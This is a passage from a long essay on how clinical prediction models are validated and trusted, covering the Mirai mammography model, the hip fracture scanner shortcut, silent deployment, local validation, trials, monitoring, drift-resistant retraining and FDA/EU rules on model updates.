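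A standard mammogram has four images, two of each breast. In Mirai, one neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second combines the four lists. A third part estimates the Tyrer-Cuzick risk factors from the images, so hospitals that haven't recorded them can still use the model. The last part starts from a base risk and adds zero or more for each further year, so the five-year risk can't be lower than the two-year risk. If a woman left follow-up after three years, Mirai, like QRISK3, counts her only for those three years.

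In 7,005 other women from the same hospital, Mirai had a c-statistic of 0.76 with recorded risk factors and 0.75 without them, so nearly all its ability to rank women comes from the images. Tyrer-Cuzick's was 0.64. (These figures use a version of the c-statistic that covers all five years at once.)

Yala and colleagues also found that Mirai flagged 41.5% of future cancers, while the 20% lifetime threshold on Tyrer-Cuzick flagged 22.9% with about the same share of false alarms. This comparison gives Mirai an advantage, because a 35-year-old with a strong family history can have a high lifetime risk and a low five-year one. The c-statistics for five-year risk are a fairer comparison, and Mirai's is still much higher, at 0.76 against 0.62 for Tyrer-Cuzick.

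### Seven hospitals in five countries

The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* reports the larger validation, which used 128,793 mammograms. Of these, 3,815 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years. In *ClinValAI*, Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues (2024) also tested Mirai at the University of Washington and compared the results with the earlier ones. The last column of the table leaves out cancers that doctors found within six months of the mammogram.

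| Hospital or health system | Women | Mammograms followed by cancer | c-statistic | c-statistic without early cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, US | 7,005 | 588 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Novant, US | 5,887 | 235 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Emory, US | 16,495 | 1,003 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Maccabi-Assuta, Israel | 6,189 | 186 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 7,353 | 1,413 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Chang Gung, Taiwan | 13,356 | 244 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
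| Barretos, Brazil | 5,900 | 146 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| University of Washington, US | 14,291 | 543 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Massachusetts General supplied the training data, so its row reports an internal test, even though the women tested were not the ones used in training. The other hospitals had no part in training. Even the smallest of these tests included 146 cancers, while CHA2DS2-VASc entered the European guidelines on the basis of 25 events.

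Later tests gave results closer to those in the last column. *Performance of clinical breast cancer risk prediction models* (2026) compared Mirai with Gail, Tyrer-Cuzick and a third clinical score in 12,308 women at the Mayo Clinic. Mirai's c-statistic was 0.71, slightly higher than the clinical scores, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.68. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 0.71 for Mirai in predicting invasive cancer, against 0.53 for breast density alone.

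### Predicting a cancer or spotting one

The early cancers matter because a mammogram may already show a tumour. Detecting it counts as a correct prediction, although the radiologist reading the same image would often have found it anyway. At Massachusetts General, doctors found 147 of the 588 cancers within six months of the mammogram. Mirai's c-statistic for five-year risk there was 0.76 with these cases and 0.71 without them, which implies roughly 0.9 for the early cancers alone. At the University of Washington, doctors found only 70 of the 543 cancers that early, which probably explains much of the lower overall c-statistic there.

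*Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026), a review of 41 studies, found the same effect in other image models, with a median c-statistic of 0.75 when researchers included cancers found at the same screening and 0.68 when they didn't. Tyrer-Cuzick can't detect tumours, so part of Mirai's advantage over it comes from detecting existing cancers. When Yala and colleagues excluded the early cancers, Mirai still ranked women significantly better than Tyrer-Cuzick did.

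Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from detecting tumours too small or faint for the radiologist to notice. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk from Mammograms* describes a study that ran an open-source deep learning model on each woman's past mammograms. Among women who developed cancer, the median score rose from 2.1 on mammograms taken five or six years before diagnosis to 6.6 on the last one, with the fastest rise in the final two years. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that Mirai reached 0.67 for five-year risk, while three models trained only to detect cancer reached 0.63 to 0.65.

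Researchers in Chicago tested Mirai on mirrored images. According to RSNA's *Evaluation of Mirai on ChiMEC high-risk cohort*, the results suggest that the model may depend on precancerous changes in the breast where the tumour later appears.

An early warning is useful to a woman however the model arrives at it, but the right response depends on the reason for the warning. A woman with a hidden tumour needs another scan soon, whereas one with a raised long-term risk may benefit from taking a preventive drug for years.

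### Are the percentages right?

Only six of the 41 studies in the review reported calibration. Ramwala and colleagues reported it for Mirai. Over all 26,449 mammograms, the five-year predictions were close to the observed rates, with a calibration slope of 1.03. Excluding the early cancers lowered the slope to 0.66, which means the predictions were too extreme.

The one-year predictions did much worse, averaging about 0.43%. Once the early cancers were excluded, only 18 of the remaining 26,379 mammograms (0.07%) preceded a diagnosis within the year. Mirai's one-year figure is therefore about six times too high on average when a radiologist has already read the mammogram and found nothing. The model was trained on images that included tumours doctors were about to find, so its percentages apply to women whose mammograms nobody has read yet.

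In the Mayo Clinic study, Mirai's observed-to-expected ratio was 0.96 for all breast cancers and 0.68 for invasive ones. Both ratios use the same prediction of about 260 cancers; 250 occurred, of which 176 were invasive. By the same arithmetic, Gail's ratio of 1.22 for all cancers becomes 0.86 for invasive ones. A doctor quoting a risk percentage from either model needs to know which cancers it covers. Mirai also overestimated risk among the half of women at lowest risk, even though its overall ratio was close to 1.

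The total numbers make the evidence on different groups look stronger than it is. The Massachusetts test included only 21 mammograms from African American women who later developed cancer, and the c-statistic for African American women was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.90). In a better test at Emory, Mirai flagged 33.9% of future cancers in Black women and 40.0% in White women, with false alarm rates of 9.3% and 8.1%. The ASCO Post calls these results similar, though both figures are slightly worse for Black women. The Washington researchers found no significant differences by race, age or breast density.

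### Years of follow-up already in storage

Anyone with an archive of mammograms linked to a cancer registry can immediately test a new image model on years of outcomes, whereas Framingham's investigators had to examine people and then wait for some of them to fall ill. In a British comparison of four models, the fastest took about 8 seconds per examination, so it could score all 112,621 examinations in the study in less than 11 days.

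Images suit this kind of test better than questionnaires because the file contains everything the model needs. Karolinska and Chang Gung had no record of the women's risk factors, so Yala and colleagues could run Mirai there but not Tyrer-Cuzick, an older, simpler model. Nobody had seen a Mirai score when these women had their mammograms, so no doctor could have acted on one and changed the outcomes that researchers later counted, as may have happened with Epic's sepsis alerts.

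However, stored images can't replace every part of a long record. Most of the images in the tests date from 2008 to 2016, about a decade of practice, and a model that works on them may not work on newer ones. Many clinics now take three-dimensional mammograms, but 37 of the 41 studies in the review used two-dimensional ones. *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* (Allegretto, 2025) reports encouraging but preliminary results on two-dimensional images that newer machines generate from three-dimensional scans.

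Screening changes too, and if radiologists get better at finding faint tumours, perhaps with the help of other AI models, fewer will be left for Mirai to "predict". Comparing countries partly tests this, because Britain invites women every three years, while many American women go every year. HealthDay's *Risk scores generated by AI algorithm can ID interval breast cancers* (2025) describes a test of Mirai on 134,217 British examinations that radiologists had judged clear, after which 524 cancers appeared before the next screening. According to *DL risk scores flag interval cancers in breast screening*, Mirai's discrimination was in the high 0.6s to low 0.7s, so it held up reasonably well under a different schedule.

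Tests on stored mammograms cannot show what happens when doctors act on the score. Women with high scores might have extra MRI scans, which would find some cancers early but would also find others that would never have caused harm and produce many false alarms. The extra scans would also increase diagnoses in the short term, which could make Mirai's predictions look too low. Preventive drugs would reduce diagnoses, which could make the predictions look too high.

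### Hip fractures and the scanner problem

An X-ray also contains information about how and why it was taken. The hip fracture model whose c-statistic fell from 0.78 to 0.52 in a matched test relied almost entirely on such information. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained it on 17,587 X-rays from a New York hospital system, only 572 of them from patients with a fracture. They could also predict from the images which scanner model had taken the X-ray (c-statistic 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79).

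Facts about how the hospital handled the case predicted fractures better on their own (0.89) than the image did (0.78). Patients with a suspected fracture may go to a particular department with its own machine, so recognising the machine helps a model predict a fracture. This clue works just as well in a randomly chosen test set from the same hospitals, so Badgeley and colleagues needed the matched test to expose the problem.

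Not all image models fail this way. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another group's hip fracture model, and its c-statistic stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer facts for matching patients. That model had learned from about twice as many X-rays, with a higher share of fractures, and it zoomed in on the hip joint before predicting.

Screening mammograms offer fewer clues of this sort, because nearly all the women come for the same routine reason, but the images can still differ from one machine to another. Yala and colleagues found that they could partly identify the machine from the risk scores of an early version of Mirai (c-statistic 0.76). They then added a second network to predict the machine from Mirai's internal summary of the mammogram, and adjusted Mirai's weights until the second network failed. Afterwards the c-statistic for identifying the machine was 0.50,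 no better than guessing.

This may be one reason Mirai transferred better than an earlier image model from the same hospital. At its Massachusetts threshold, the earlier model flagged just 0.6% of future cancers at Karolinska and 2.2% at Chang Gung. Mirai, at its own Massachusetts threshold, flagged 26.0% and 37.4%. The earlier model still ranked the Swedish women by risk fairly well (0.75), but the risks it predicted were far too low for the threshold to work.

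Mirai's training images all came from Hologic machines, so images from other makes are a harder test. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a c-statistic of 0.63 on Hologic machines in Mexico and 0.55 on another make, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran Mirai and three other models on Philips and GE images from two British screening sites. All the mammograms had been judged clear, but 1,225 of the women later had cancer. The c-statistics ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 on Philips machines and from 0.68 to 0.72 on GE machines.

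One of the four models did significantly worse on Philips images, but readers can't tell whether it was Mirai, because the researchers had agreed with the companies not to name the models. That restriction is odd for Mirai, whose code anyone can download. The study is still reassuring about shortcuts such as recognising the make of machine. Every woman at a given site had the same make, so recognising it could not have helped, and even the weakest model ranked women better than chance. Rothwell and colleagues also had to leave out 17% of mammograms, mostly because those mammograms didn't consist of exactly the four standard images.

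### Clairity Breast and the 2026 guideline

In 2025 the FDA authorised Clairity Breast, a separate commercial model that estimates five-year risk from a mammogram alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *Deep learning predicts breast cancer risk in multinational study* reports that the Clairity research group used 318,101 mammograms from 129,498 women at seven centres in the United States, Europe and South America. The group set aside 46,104 examinations for testing. In a later study, covered in The ASCO Post's *Image-only AI model outperforms breast density for 5-year breast cancer risk stratification*, the model separated women by risk more precisely than breast density did.

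This large body of data again comes from stored images. Constance Lehman, a senior author of both the density study and the 2021 Mirai paper, is Clairity's chief executive, according to The ASCO Post's *Changes in AI mammogram risk scores over time*. The two models have different weights, so we can learn little about the accuracy of Clairity's percentages from the independent tests of Mirai.

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, added image-based AI scores to its guidelines in 2026. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* reports that women aged 35 or older with a five-year risk above 1.7% should consider MRI as well as a yearly mammogram. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables* notes that either the Gail model or an AI score can be used to estimate this risk.

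Using one threshold for both is questionable because different models can give different numbers for the same person, which is why American heart guidelines lowered their threshold when they adopted PREVENT. Gail counts only invasive cancers, so a model that also counts non-invasive ones will give higher numbers for the same woman. Mirai's average five-year prediction at the University of Washington was about 2%. In the study of past mammograms, the median score of women who stayed free of cancer was between 1.8 and 2.2 at every point. If those scores are percentages, as they appear to be, more than half of these women would have qualified to consider an MRI. The guideline says only "consider", but DenseBreast-info also points out that access to MRI is limited.

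### Mirai in a working clinic

All 41 studies in the 2026 review used old records. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) instead used Mirai while women were still in the clinic, at an American hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Mirai scored each of 4,145 screening mammograms right away and flagged those above a threshold meant to identify the top 10% of one-year risk. On some days, flagged women could have a radiologist read their mammogram immediately and, if necessary, have further imaging the same day. On other days, flagged women went through the usual process.

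Among women who needed further imaging, the median time from screening to the end of that imaging fell from about 36 days to 1.3 hours. The time saved came from reading the mammograms immediately, which would have helped any woman, and Mirai was used to select who got an immediate reading. The selection worked fairly well, since the 12.7% of women flagged included 17 of the 25 whose cancers were found through screening, though the other eight would have had the usual wait.

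Radiologists also called back more of the women in the fast group for further imaging, 31.0% compared with 21.5% of flagged women on ordinary days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to request images when they knew a woman had a high score and she was still in the building. They found 6 cancers among the 100 women in the fast group and 10 among the 410 others, a difference that could be chance. They grouped women by day of visit, without randomisation, and measured delays rather than survival. Their use of Mirai was also closer to detection than to long-range prediction, so the study doesn't show whether a woman with a clear mammogram and a high five-year score does better if her doctor acts on the score.

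## What a long record shows and what can replace it

Within a few years of Mirai's release, researchers had tested it on thousands of cancers, because they could use stored mammograms instead of waiting for new cases. Doctors have used the Apgar score for more than 70 years. A record that long can include tests at many sites and in many periods. Because the score's formula is public and unchanged, every test adds to what we know about the same rule. People have also had time to find its faults. For a few scores, trials have tested what happens when doctors use them.

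The Pneumonia Severity Index has all of these. The Apgar score lacks a trial, and the American transplant network has changed MELD's formula twice. CHA2DS2-VASc had little more than a public formula and one small study when European guideline writers adopted it.

### From past tests to the next hospital

Trusting a score because of its record means assuming that it will do as well at the next hospital as it did at earlier ones. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this assumption is never safe and that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all. Patients and measurements vary between places and over time, so each test measures only how well a model did in one place during one period.

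One example is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, and its pooled c-statistic was 0.77. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site should fall 95% of the time, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The predicted risks were even less dependable. The pooled ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might predict four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

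COVID-19 is probably an extreme case, since treatment and death rates changed within months. For a more typical figure, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models for cardiovascular disease. They found that one model's c-statistic typically varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If each past test was large enough for chance to matter little, the prediction interval for a new site is roughly

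average c-statistic ± 1.96 × √(τ² + τ² / k)

where τ is the standard deviation between settings and k is the number of past tests. With τ at 0.05, the margin is 0.12 after two tests, 0.10 after ten and still 0.10 after a hundred. More tests give a better estimate of the average, but they can't tell a hospital whether it will be above or below it. A model that averages 0.70 could score 0.60 at one hospital and 0.80 at another.

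If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 of its own patients, 100 of whom have the outcome, and the c-statistic is about 0.75, the margin of error is about 0.06. The hospital learns more about the model's c-statistic for its patients from one test of this size than from any number of tests elsewhere.

Reviews that pool many models report even wider intervals.

| What the researchers pooled | Average c-statistic | Expected range at a new site |
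|---|---|---|
| One COVID-19 model in 24 groups of patients | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| AI models for sepsis, 34 reports | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Models for prolonged opioid use after surgery, 35 estimates | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.93 |

The sepsis figures come from *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* and the opioid figures from *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*. Both ranges overstate the uncertainty for a hospital that has chosen a model, because they include differences between models as well as between hospitals. But the confidence interval for the sepsis average is only 0.89 to 0.93, and a buyer could easily mistake it for the range to expect.

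A long record is still worth having. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from tens of recent tests in varied settings would be reassuring. Many tests also show how much a model's performance varies, which two or three can't. They can also show which aspects of performance hold up in new settings. Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration usually varies more than discrimination between places and periods, as it did for Framingham and EuroSCORE. The records of those two scores are therefore good evidence that they will rank patients reasonably well at the next hospital, but poor evidence that the risk percentages they give will be accurate there.

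### The scores that nobody used

The scores in this history are also a selected group. Doctors routinely use very few of the hundreds of published models for COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 469 models that had been externally validated at least once, and even in that group the median was two validations. Two versions of the Framingham score and their American successor had 112 validations in total.

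This selection can make early results look too good. Suppose 100 scores all have a true average c-statistic of 0.70, and their first published results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest result will be about 0.83 by luck alone. If doctors adopt that score, later studies will find something close to 0.70. CHADS2 followed this pattern, with 0.82 in its first study and about 0.69 in larger ones. Tests done after a score has become well known don't have this problem, so they deserve more weight than the study that first drew attention to it.

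A score's survival is some evidence of its quality if hospitals drop the scores that do badly. But much of the spread of the Apgar score and CHA2DS2-VASc came from convenience and guidelines. An equally accurate score that needed an unusual blood test might have disappeared.

Selection also distorts the comparison between old scores and new models. A fairer comparison with every machine learning model published last year would include all the simple scores from the 1990s, not just the few that lasted.

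### What a new model can have instead

A new model can't have decades of use, but most of what those decades provide has a substitute.

| Part of a long record | Substitute for a new model | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at many sites | Stored records from many hospitals, then a local test | Small hospitals have too few events for a precise local test |
| Tests over many years | Stored records from past years, then monitoring | Nobody can test the model on future changes in care |
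| An unchanged public formula | A fixed version that outsiders can run | Results for one version may not apply to the next |
| Known faults | Deliberate searches for faults | Faults that nobody thinks to look for |
| Trials of use | Trials of the new model | Little, since few old scores have them |

Knowledge of faults is the hardest part of a long record to replace. Time alone doesn't reveal faults, as women's long wait for a correction to MELD showed. Before a model is released, researchers can compare its results between groups of patients and look for implausible predictions. Long use adds a wider range of people with their own reasons to look, such as the young patient who asked how the British liver score worked. A developer can reproduce only some of this by letting outsiders run the model.

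### Running a model silently

Before relying on a model, a hospital can run it silently. The software receives live patient data and stores its predictions, but doctors and nurses don't see them. After some months, the hospital compares the predictions with what happened to the patients.

A silent run is a more realistic test than one on old records, because the model has to work with data that arrive late, incomplete or wrong. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive each day. Because nobody sees the predictions, they can't affect the outcomes.

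However, the outcomes still depend on the usual care, so a silent run would not have exposed the pneumonia network's mistake about asthma. A silent run also cannot show whether staff would respond to the alerts.

Silent alerts can help answer that question if they serve as the control in a trial. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the plan for SCREEN, a trial on 45 hospital wards. The alerts used qSOFA, a simple score with one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. For the first two months, the system ran silently on every ward. Then, every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order, until they were visible on all 45.

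The trial included 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with visible alerts. This is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies of Epic's alerts, because wards switched to visible alerts in random order and the software ran both before and after the switch. But the trial lasted from October 2019 to July 2021, and more wards had visible alerts as the pandemic went on, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time.

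### Testing the model again at every hospital

In *All models are local* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that hospitals should go further and replace external validation with repeated local validation. A hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it without showing doctors its output, and use the data from that run to adjust it. Once doctors were using the model, the hospital would repeat the tests at regular intervals. Software companies already maintain many of their machine learning models in a similar way.

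Youssef and colleagues base their argument partly on the models' inputs. Many models use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order and when. The same test order can reflect strong suspicion of a disease at one hospital and routine practice at another. They suggest that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, we should wonder how that was possible. They conclude that a model with such inputs perhaps should not work everywhere.

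The figures from van Leeuwen and colleagues support local testing, whether or not a model has inputs of this kind. But Youssef and colleagues go too far when they also say that external validation may not even be necessary. A hospital can't run every available model silently, so it needs results from elsewhere to decide which ones to try. A small hospital may never have enough events for a useful test of its own. A hospital that adjusts the model with data from the silent run needs more patients, and more time, to test the adjusted version.

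A hospital's local results also help others only if it publishes them. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model was a local validation that became important because the researchers reported it in a journal, where other customers could read it. If hundreds of hospitals test a model without publishing the results, each may learn whether the model works there, but not how much its performance varies between hospitals.

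### What trials can add

A trial can measure whether patients do better when doctors use a new model, which is evidence most famous scores never had. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of a model that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG) and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The researchers randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to an alert group or a control group. If a patient in the alert group had a high predicted risk, the doctor received a report and a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

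Topol observes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had aimed mainly to reduce deaths. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, included no other randomised trial that reported lower mortality as its main result.

The benefit appeared mostly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as it should if the alerts worked. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. But the researchers say they don't yet fully understand how the alerts reduced deaths. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. That reduction of more than 90% looks implausibly large. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so there must have been few deaths.

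The overall result was also only just statistically significant. If the alerts reduce mortality from 4.3% to 3.6%, a second trial of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference. One trial at two hospitals is a good reason to run another, but if the second trial didn't find a significant difference, that would not by itself prove that the alerts don't work.

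Later trials of other models have been less encouraging. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of a model that screens ECGs for signs that the heart pumps too weakly. About 17% of patients in each group had an ultrasound scan of the heart, the usual next test, and death rates did not differ significantly (4.3% with the model and 4.5% without).

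In the Netherlands, researchers tested a machine learning score for emergency patients that predicts death within 31 days. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), it had a c-statistic of 0.84 and ranked patients better than the standard scores in the trial. But doctors changed their treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw, so the score could have done little to save lives, despite its accuracy.

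*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. The main analysis of deaths included six trials with 13,716 observations. Compared with usual care, the odds ratio for death was 0.91 with alerts from fixed rules (95% credible interval 0.35 to 2.30) and 1.22 with alerts from statistical or machine learning models (0.61 to 2.31). Both intervals include large benefits and large harms. No trial had compared the two kinds of alert directly.

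These results look worse than the evidence as a whole because the main analysis left out two of the largest trials with good results. It excluded SCREEN because that trial counted deaths over 90 days instead of 30, and CONCERN, the system that uses nurses' records, because its trial also covered intensive care units. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN, the odds ratio for fixed rules became 0.86, with a narrower range of 0.53 to 1.41. They also give a corrected figure of about 4% for CONCERN's reduction in the length of hospital stays.

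There is trial evidence for a three-item score and for a neural network that nobody can follow, but other models that rank patients well have had disappointing results. A trial tests both the model and the way it is used, including who receives the alert and what they can do about it, so its result may not hold at a hospital that uses the same model with fewer staff.

### How long monitoring takes

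Once doctors use a model, the hospital can keep comparing predicted and observed events. This takes longer than one might expect, because the number of events varies by chance. For a fairly rare outcome, if a model correctly predicts E events, the number that occur has a standard deviation of about √E. The observed-to-expected ratio will then fall within

1 ± 1.96 / √E

about 95% of the time. To tell a 20% error from chance, the margin has to shrink to 0.2, so E must be (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96. A hospital that expects 30 events a year needs more than three years to reach that number.

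| Error in average risk | Expected events needed | Time at 30 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 6 months |
| 30% | 43 | 17 months |
| 20% | 96 | 3.2 years |
| 10% | 384 | 13 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because with 96 expected events a hospital would detect a real 20% error in its model only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital needs about 200 events, or six to seven years of data. The usual rule of thumb for validation studies gives much the same answer.

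Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. British and Irish heart surgeons were recording about 900 deaths a year by 2011, so their register would reach 96 deaths in under six weeks. But pooling works only if the hospitals use the same model, which rules out locally tuned ones such as the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Pooling can also hide a problem at one hospital if the others have good results.

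Some faults can be detected before patient outcomes are known. If the average predicted risk doubles overnight, a broken data feed or a new laboratory code is more likely to be the cause than a sudden change in the patients. Gradual improvements in care, which probably caused most of EuroSCORE's drift, can't be detected this way.

Monitoring is harder still because doctors respond to a model's predictions, which can make a good model look inaccurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn of a more dangerous case, a harmful model that still looks accurate. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of a group of very ill patients will die even with intensive care, when the true figure is 60%. Doctors therefore withhold intensive care, and 90% die. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is a perfect 1.0,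 although 30 of every 100 patients died because of the prediction.

A hospital could detect this error by hiding the model's predictions from clinicians for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. In that group, 60 of every 100 patients would die instead of the predicted 90, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.67. But a hospital confident enough to use a model will be reluctant to withhold it from anyone, particularly if a trial has shown a benefit.

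### A model that changes every year

Monitoring also works only if the model stays the same long enough to be judged. Developers can retrain a machine learning model every year to keep up with changes in care, but then each version has only a year's record. A hospital with 30 expected events a year would replace each version after 30 expected events. The margin of error would still be about 36%, so the hospital could not detect a smaller error in any one version. If the model predicted five-year risk, the hospital would be starting its sixth version when the first patients completed their five years.

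In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by building a model that needs replacing less often. They say frequent retraining is rarely feasible because of the cost of having experts label new data, the computing required and regulatory hurdles. They used the health records of people with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts in the year after a visit. During those years, American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes and the pandemic began.

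Their method, ADAPT, first fits a separate regression to each past period and to current data. It then treats weighted mixtures of these regressions as possible futures and discards any that predict poorly for current patients. Finally, it chooses the model whose worst performance across the remaining futures is as good as possible.

Suppose a diagnosis had a coefficient of 0.6 in older records and has one of 1.0 today, and that mixtures of the two with a coefficient as low as 0.8 still predict current patients' outcomes well enough. A model that uses 1.0 fits today's patients best, but its coefficient could be off by 0.2 if the true value falls to 0.8. Using 0.9 instead loses a little accuracy now but keeps that error to at most 0.1, as long as the true value stays between 0.8 and 1.0.

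Xiong and colleagues report that the model's performance was more stable than that of competing methods through both the change of codes and the pandemic. They also tested it on records from Duke University's hospitals. The method protects best when future data resemble a mixture of data from past periods. Data collected after a new treatment halves the death rate may not resemble any earlier period. Heart surgery changed between 1995 and 2011 in a way that no mixture of earlier years would have captured.

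If developers retrain a model every year, trust has to rest on how they update it. They can test their updating method on stored records by training a model on data up to 2015 and testing it on 2016, then training on data up to 2016 and testing it on 2017, and so on. Ten good results in a row would give the method something like a track record. Siregar and colleagues used a similar procedure on Dutch operations to test methods of updating EuroSCORE.

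A long record can't rule out a mistake in the latest update, like the untested change that the British transplant service accidentally made to its liver scheme. A sensible precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same patients before switching, which shows whose predicted risk has changed and by how much. This comparison won't show which version is right, but the hospital can ask doctors to look at the patients for whom the two disagree most.

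### How regulators treat updates

The FDA now lets companies get approval for some updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Retraining a model on data from more recent patients is an obvious change to include.

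The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has since published guidance on them for medical software in general. The forum's guidance assumes that planned changes won't alter a device's intended use, and the FDA mostly takes the same position. For example, a company could not use a plan to turn a sepsis warning into a test for heart failure.

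Other American rules are unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design through use. In October 2026 the agency still listed finishing it as a priority, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

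Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and they were part of the original assessment. European medical device law also applies, and for devices that need outside certification, the certifying body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

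These arrangements make it easier to keep a model up to date. But a regulator that accepts a plan judges the company's method of updating before most of the updates exist. To find out whether the method works, doctors would need the test results for each version, including any the company decided not to release.
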